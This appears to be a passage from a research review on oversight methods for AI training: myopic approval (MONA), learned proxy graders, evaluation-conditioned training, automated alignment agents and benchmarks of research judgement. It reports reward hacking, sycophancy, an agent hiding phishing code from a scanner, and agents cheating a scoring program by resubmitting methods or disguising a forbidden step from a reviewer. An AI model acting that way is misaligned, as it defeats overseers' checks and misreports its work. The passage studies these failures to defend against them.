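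In one hypothetical example, an agent trained to make money discovers phishing. A scanner checks its messages for malicious code. With ordinary training, the agent can learn to compress the code first, because doing so leads to reward when the message gets through. With MONA, the overseer approves of compressing the code only if they see some use for it. This would avoid one way in which penalties teach agents to hide bad behavior. But if the agent compresses and sends the code in a single step, the reward for getting past the scanner reinforces both.

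MONA also removes only the incentive that this training creates. A model that had already learned to pursue high scores, as Hacker-Opus had, might still carry out a hack over many steps.

### How much the overseer has to foresee

An overseer could make better forecasts by simulating what happens next, but this can bring back the hacks. In a variant of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues gave each summary to a second, fixed model and based approval on the quality of that model's decision. The first model learned to influence the decision through the tone of its summary, and nationality again affected the outcome. They expect a prediction market to have a similar flaw, because traders would notice the hidden signal and correctly forecast a high reward without revealing the signal to anyone.

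This conflicts with the hindsight simulation that Liang and colleagues propose, and which is better probably depends on the kind of hack. A false claim about a television is a single-step hack, which an evaluator can catch after seeing the outcome. Over a longer task, an agent may be able to influence the outcome that the evaluator sees, and would then be rewarded for doing so. Farquhar and colleagues would rely on foresight and use other methods against single-step hacks.

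Rewarding approved steps discourages good ideas that the overseer can't appreciate, a drawback Silver and Sutton warn about. A human overseer would probably have given little approval to AlphaGo's Move 37 against Lee Sedol, which top players at first thought was a blunder. There is no reason to accept this drawback in Go, where the rules determine who won, but it may be worth accepting when the measured result is easy to fake and a mistake could be disastrous.

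MONA can still outperform its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if an expert can perfectly estimate how well they would do after each possible action, a system that always takes the action with the best estimate does at least as well as the expert. It may do better because the expert doesn't always choose that action.

Heath tested a more realistic overseer on the camera task by training simple models to supply the approval. The best run had no hacks, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that fails this often has little chance to hack, so the result is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

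### Use by developers

There seems to be no public report of a developer training a released model with MONA. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using it on the systems of early 2025, because they thought those systems were too weak, and their uses too unimportant, to justify the loss in performance. They recommended better monitoring first. The Hugging Face break-in has since weakened their argument. Google DeepMind's priorities have also changed. According to *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, its alignment researchers now want to cover the possibility that near-future Gemini models will drive AI research, and they work closely with the Gemini teams to get their projects into production.

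Developers already do something similar to rewarding approved steps when they train a chatbot on ratings of single replies, because a later rating doesn't change the reward for an earlier reply. The approach differs most from usual training for agents, which developers often reward for completing a whole task.

*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026), which shares an author with MONA, presents a way to keep outcome rewards while making the learned strategy readable. The method improves a model's score by rewriting its instructions instead of changing its parameters. When the reward had a loophole, the resulting instructions described the hack in plain language. Deleting those passages made the model behave better and preserved its legitimate gains. A person can therefore review the whole strategy at once instead of approving every step, but only if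 the instructions capture it and the person recognises the hack.

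## Tasks that no automatic check can grade

Whoever approves a step must judge whether it is good, and for much useful work no program can help. Writing short stories, conducting diplomacy and writing research proposals are fuzzy tasks because nobody can check the results objectively. Experts can judge some of this work well but slowly. On other fuzzy tasks, they disagree.

### Training on an expert's written comments

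Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, take the case where an expert judges well but has time for only a small fraction of what the model writes. Their training loop has four steps:

1. Train the policy against a proxy reward model, here a language model that grades each output.
2. Stop when overoptimisation sets in and the expert's scores start to fall.
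3. Collect the expert's written comments on fresh outputs.
4. Use the comments to update the proxy, then continue training.

In the experiments, a stronger language model served as the expert. In one task, Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word stories on a topic of one to five words, and Claude Opus 4.1 commented on them. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for an alignment project and planned the best first experiment, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. The proxy was always built on the same model as the policy, so it was a much weaker judge than the expert.

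To find out how much improvement was possible, Ye and Benton first trained each model directly on the expert's scores. This took on the order of 100,000 graded outputs and raised the score by 39 points out of 100 for the stories and by 18 points for the research plans. The table shows how much of that gain each of the other methods recovered, and how much less expert input it used than direct training.

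| How the proxy learned to grade | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| It used the expert's grading instructions and no comments | 8% | 39% |
| It followed a rubric based on the expert's comments | Up to 35%, with about 50 times less input | About 35%, with about 30 times less |
| It trained on the expert's comments | About 80%, with up to 20 times less, or 100%, with 3 times less | 100%, with 10 times less |

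Rubrics helped with the stories, but nearly all of the benefit came from the first rubric, not later revisions. For the research plans, rubrics did no better than the original grading instructions. Changing the proxy's parameters worked much better than changing its prompt, and the same was true of the policy. Ye and Benton tried rewriting the policy's instructions instead of training it, much as Biddulph and Carroll did to keep a strategy readable. This recovered none of the gain on stories and 25% of the gain on research plans.

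Comments mattered more than scores. A proxy trained only to predict the expert's scores began to mislead the policy within 200 steps of every update, even with the largest amount of expert data. Proxies trained on comments remained reliable for the 500 to 800 steps between updates. In a version without scores, the proxy read the expert's comments and wrote an assessment of the story, then trained to produce such assessments without seeing the comments. This recovered about 80% of the gain, the same as training on comments and scores together.

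A likely reason is that a score alone has too many possible explanations. Suppose the expert gives a story 40 out of 100 because a stranger turns up at the end and solves everything. If the other low-scoring stories happen to be short, a proxy given only the scores may learn to mark down short stories, and the policy will then write longer ones with the same bad endings. The expert's comment identifies the fault, so the proxy can recognise it in stories unlike any it has been given. The experiment doesn't isolate this effect, because the score-only proxy also had to give a number directly, while the other proxies wrote out their reasoning first.

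Ye and Benton also looked for a way to predict whether a proxy will be useful before training against it. If a small update makes each output more likely in proportion to its advantage under the proxy, then

change in expert score ≈ η × average of (expert score × proxy advantage)

where η is the size of the update. Advantages average zero within a group, so the right-hand side is positive when the proxy gives above-average marks to outputs that the expert also likes. This worked as a rough guide for choosing between similar proxies. But the agreement between proxy and expert shrank as training went on, and the expert's score sometimes fell while the agreement was still positive.

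The method still needs a lot of expert time. The story rubrics used about 3,000 expert judgements in total, a fiftieth of the roughly 150,000 for direct training. A twentyfold reduction from that 150,000 would leave about 7,500. At ten minutes each, that is 1,250 expert hours to improve one small model's short stories. With rubrics, most of the expert's work also went into checking rather than teaching. Each story rubric drew on comments about only ten outputs, but choosing among 20 candidate rubrics took 800 graded outputs, and checking for overoptimisation took another 100 every 50 steps.

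Nobody has shown that the savings carry over to human experts, whose preferences are probably less consistent than a model's. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice. Recovering 100% of the gain means only that Claude Opus rated the results as highly as those from direct training. If Opus overrates a certain kind of story, the proxy will learn to overrate it too.

### Telling the model how far to trust the feedback

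When developers know how their feedback is flawed, they can tell the model. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) attach a description of the evaluator to every training example. When the model is deployed, its prompt describes an ideal evaluator that never appeared in training. They hope the model will have learned how the evaluator affects what counts as a good answer, and can work out which answers the ideal one would rate highly.

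The researchers tried this in two settings. In the first, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to imitate political articles, each written from one of four viewpoints ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. One copy trained with labels giving each article's correct viewpoint, another with no labels, and a third with shuffled labels. The researchers then asked all three copies for unbiased answers to pairs of questions from opposite sides of an issue. The copy trained with correct labels scored 64.8% for even-handedness, compared with 49.8% without labels and 49.4% with shuffled ones.

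The original model, which had never seen the biased articles, scored 82.0%. It also refused to answer more often, but a developer who wanted only even-handedness would have done better to skip the training. The labels are useful when flawed data also teaches something the developer needs. The results also warrant caution because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the articles and the closely related Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers.

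The second setting used reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct saw a one-digit addition problem with a user's answer and had to state whether the answer was right. The reward depended on the evaluator's suggestibility, s, which varied between 0.5 and 1.5:

| User's answer | Reward if the model calls it right | Reward if the model calls it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 or s, whichever is larger | 0 |
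| Wrong | s | 1 |

When an evaluator's suggestibility, s, is 1.4, agreeing with a wrong answer earns 0.4 more reward than correcting it, and when s is 0.6, agreeing earns 0.4 less. If all values of s are equally common, the two choices earn the same reward on average, so a model that can't see s has no reason to stop flattering evaluators. A model that can see s learns to flatter only the suggestible ones. In the final test, the label set s to zero, which is outside the training range.

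The model trained with correct labels accepted wrong answers 21.6% of the time on average, compared with about 48% for the two comparison models and 47.4% before training. Its overall accuracy was 73.8%, and theirs was about 50%. In six of the nine training runs the model learned to use the label, but in the other three it stayed sycophantic. The test was also fairly easy, because every value of s below 1 already rewarded honesty. The model had to extend a pattern it had seen, rather than discover honesty from feedback that always punished honesty.

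Harris and colleagues could describe the flaws in the feedback exactly because they had built them in. On a real fuzzy task, developers may not know which way their raters are wrong. The model must also already be able to produce the better answer, which is a reasonable assumption for one-digit sums but not for a research plan. Harris and colleagues also leave a further risk untested. Their method deliberately trains a model to fit its answers to the evaluator, which is close to the trait Højmark and colleagues measured in o3. That model kept its promises when it believed a grader would reward honesty.

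### Alignment research with a score to improve

Developers want to hand AI alignment research over to AI, and automatic checks can score parts of it. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents tried to fix ten known faults in small open models. The faults included deception, sycophancy, made-up claims and compliance with disguised harmful requests, and each already had several public benchmarks.

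Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier results, wrote a short paper proposing a training method, and trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the trained model and posted the result for the other agents. For each benchmark, the score was

share of gap closed = (result after training − result before) / (1 − result before)

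A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The program combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third scores 0, although its ordinary average is 53%. The program also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

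The agents improved the score for all ten faults, closing between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap. The leading methods also helped on a benchmark the agents never saw, and the methods chosen for further tests still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 researchers, each with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and a paper on one of the faults. The researchers covered seven of the ten faults and had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. New agents that started from a researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

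Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents made about 150 attempts per fault. Taking the best of 150 also rewards luck. If 150 equally good methods had scores with a standard deviation of 2 points, the top one would score about 5 points too high by chance. The agents' lead looks even larger in Anthropic's summary, where they closed 85% of the gap on deception and the researchers closed 20%, but those figures appear to compare the agents' best methods with the average human idea.

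This study used scores to select methods, not to train the agents, whose parameters stayed the same. The small models were trained, but the rules barred training them on benchmark data. Selecting methods by score can still encourage cheating, and some agents responded by cheating. A monitor confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, agents imitated a benchmark's format in the training data or disguised a forbidden step to get it past the reviewer.

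Chen and colleagues protected their conclusions by using each test for a different purpose. They used the public benchmarks to guide the search, the hidden benchmark to help choose which leading method to examine further, and Petri, a tool that simulates difficult conversations, as a final test that had influenced neither choice. The agents' methods beat the untrained models on Petri for almost every fault.

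In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Here, though, Sonnet 5 worked to improve the same Petri score that was used to measure its success, so the result is weaker evidence of better behaviour outside Petri.

### Judging which research is worth doing

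Before the agents could start, somebody had to decide that deception was worth fixing and that a given benchmark measured it. In August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton tested this kind of judgement in *TASTE*. They asked AI models which of two safety research proposals was better and compared the answers with experienced researchers' choices.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them considered each question alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

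At first, two researchers agreed on the better proposal only 53% of the time, barely above chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% among judgements made with strong confidence. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two at least two points apart. They estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with those choices 77% of the time. These were unusually clear cases, and agreement on safety proposals in general is much lower.

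The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time. A model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60% on 92 pairs, so this result is only just above chance, and the other models' scores were within that range. Fable 5's score probably isn't all luck, because longer reasoning raised it from 48% to 60%. Longer reasoning also raised it from 46% to 58% when the model scored one proposal at a time.

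Some of the errors came from habits that are useful in other tasks. The models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, although they were instructed not to. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. Reversing the order of the proposals also changed the models' estimates by up to 25 points.

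The human choices may not be very reliable either. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that neither the researchers nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The test also can't show whether the preferred proposals would have led to better research. Anthropic defends the use of human judgement by arguing that the tasks hardest to verify have no other ground truth.

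TASTE uses its labels only to evaluate models, and Baig and colleagues recommend reserving them for that purpose. If a developer trained a model on them, the labels would have all the weaknesses of ordinary preference labels, and a high score on the same pairs would no longer show good judgement.

### Why the two results differ

The agents in Chen's study had a score to improve, while TASTE is about which work is worth doing. An agent with a score can try a bad idea, see the score drop and move on within the hour. A bad research topic may look reasonable for years, and the experiments can all succeed without anyone learning what they needed to know.

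Models design experiments well when the goal is fixed, and that is hard too, so the difficulty of the work doesn't explain the difference. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research, each with a set score. The model chose the experiments and interpreted the results, and a separate fixed agent wrote the code. Sherburn measured skill by how much computing power a researcher needed to reach a given score, so needing half as much counts as twice the skill. On this measure, Claude Opus 5.5 had 2.3 times the skill of the best human experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of their average cost.

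*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found a similar split in political science. It compared AI models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions.

One workaround is to use a measurable proxy for good judgement. *TastyBench* used how quickly a paper collects citations and found that leading models predicted this badly. It also suggests that citations may be a flawed measure. A paper on a fashionable topic can collect them quickly without being useful, and a model trained to predict citations would learn what is fashionable.

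### Better judges and checkable parts

There is some evidence that AI judges will improve. Fable 5 got better with more reasoning, and hiding a distracting question removed some errors. When Baig and colleagues gave models a grading rubric and examples of researchers' preferences, Kimi K3 reached 66%. But models given examples often relied on shortcuts, such as noting which techniques a particular researcher liked, which helps predict that researcher's choice but doesn't help judge the proposal.

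A model may learn to satisfy an AI grader instead of the user, even when the grader is a good one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at pursuing what an AI grader would rate highly, which might not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but it is what we would expect from a model trained against such graders for long enough. High benchmark scores don't establish that a model does real work well either. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real work at Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, including the two that led its index of AI capabilities.

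Another reply is that people could break a fuzzy judgement into parts and check each one, much as Ought proposed for long tasks. Baig and colleagues sorted the causes of disagreement in the recorded discussions between TASTE's researchers, which gives an idea of how well this might work.

| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique will generalise | 23% |
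| Different views of importance, tractability and novelty, or of how to combine them | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| It was unclear how far the proposals answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Misreadings, missing knowledge and different expectations, all of which concern facts, account for 49% of the disagreements. A careful second reading would correct the misreadings, and a literature search would turn up the earlier work. A small experiment could test some of the expectations, but others concerned how future AI systems will behave, and nobody can test those yet. Chen and colleagues also suggest training a model to forecast whether a research method will work, so that expensive experiments go to the most promising ideas. Its forecasts could be scored against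 the results.

Checking facts would not settle the disagreements over what matters. Suppose everyone agrees that proposal A scores 5 for importance and 2 for tractability, and that proposal B scores 3 and 5. If the two qualities count equally, B wins with an average of 4 to A's 3.5. If importance counts three times as much as tractability, A wins with a weighted average of 4.25 to B's 3.5. The ranking depends on weights that somebody has to choose.

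No study seems to have directly tested whether splitting research into checkable parts produces better research overall. Many parts that could be checked also go unchecked. Ding and colleagues examined 24 systems that automate research and found that developers had released the code for 83% of them, but the random seeds or run records needed to reproduce a result for only 38%. Even a physical check can depend on a disputed interpretation. Researchers reported that A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, had made dozens of new compounds, and later scrutiny focused on whether the lab had identified its samples correctly.

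Chen and colleagues recognise that their agents can't work on a fault until someone has built a benchmark for it. Some faults lack one because they are new, and others because they seemed too minor in weaker models to be worth measuring. To find such faults sooner, the researchers propose training a model to predict the next generation's failures from what developers knew about the last one. Its predictions would be checked against the recorded failures of past generations, so part of deciding what to measure would become a forecasting task. The model could learn only from failures that people had already noticed and thought worth recording.
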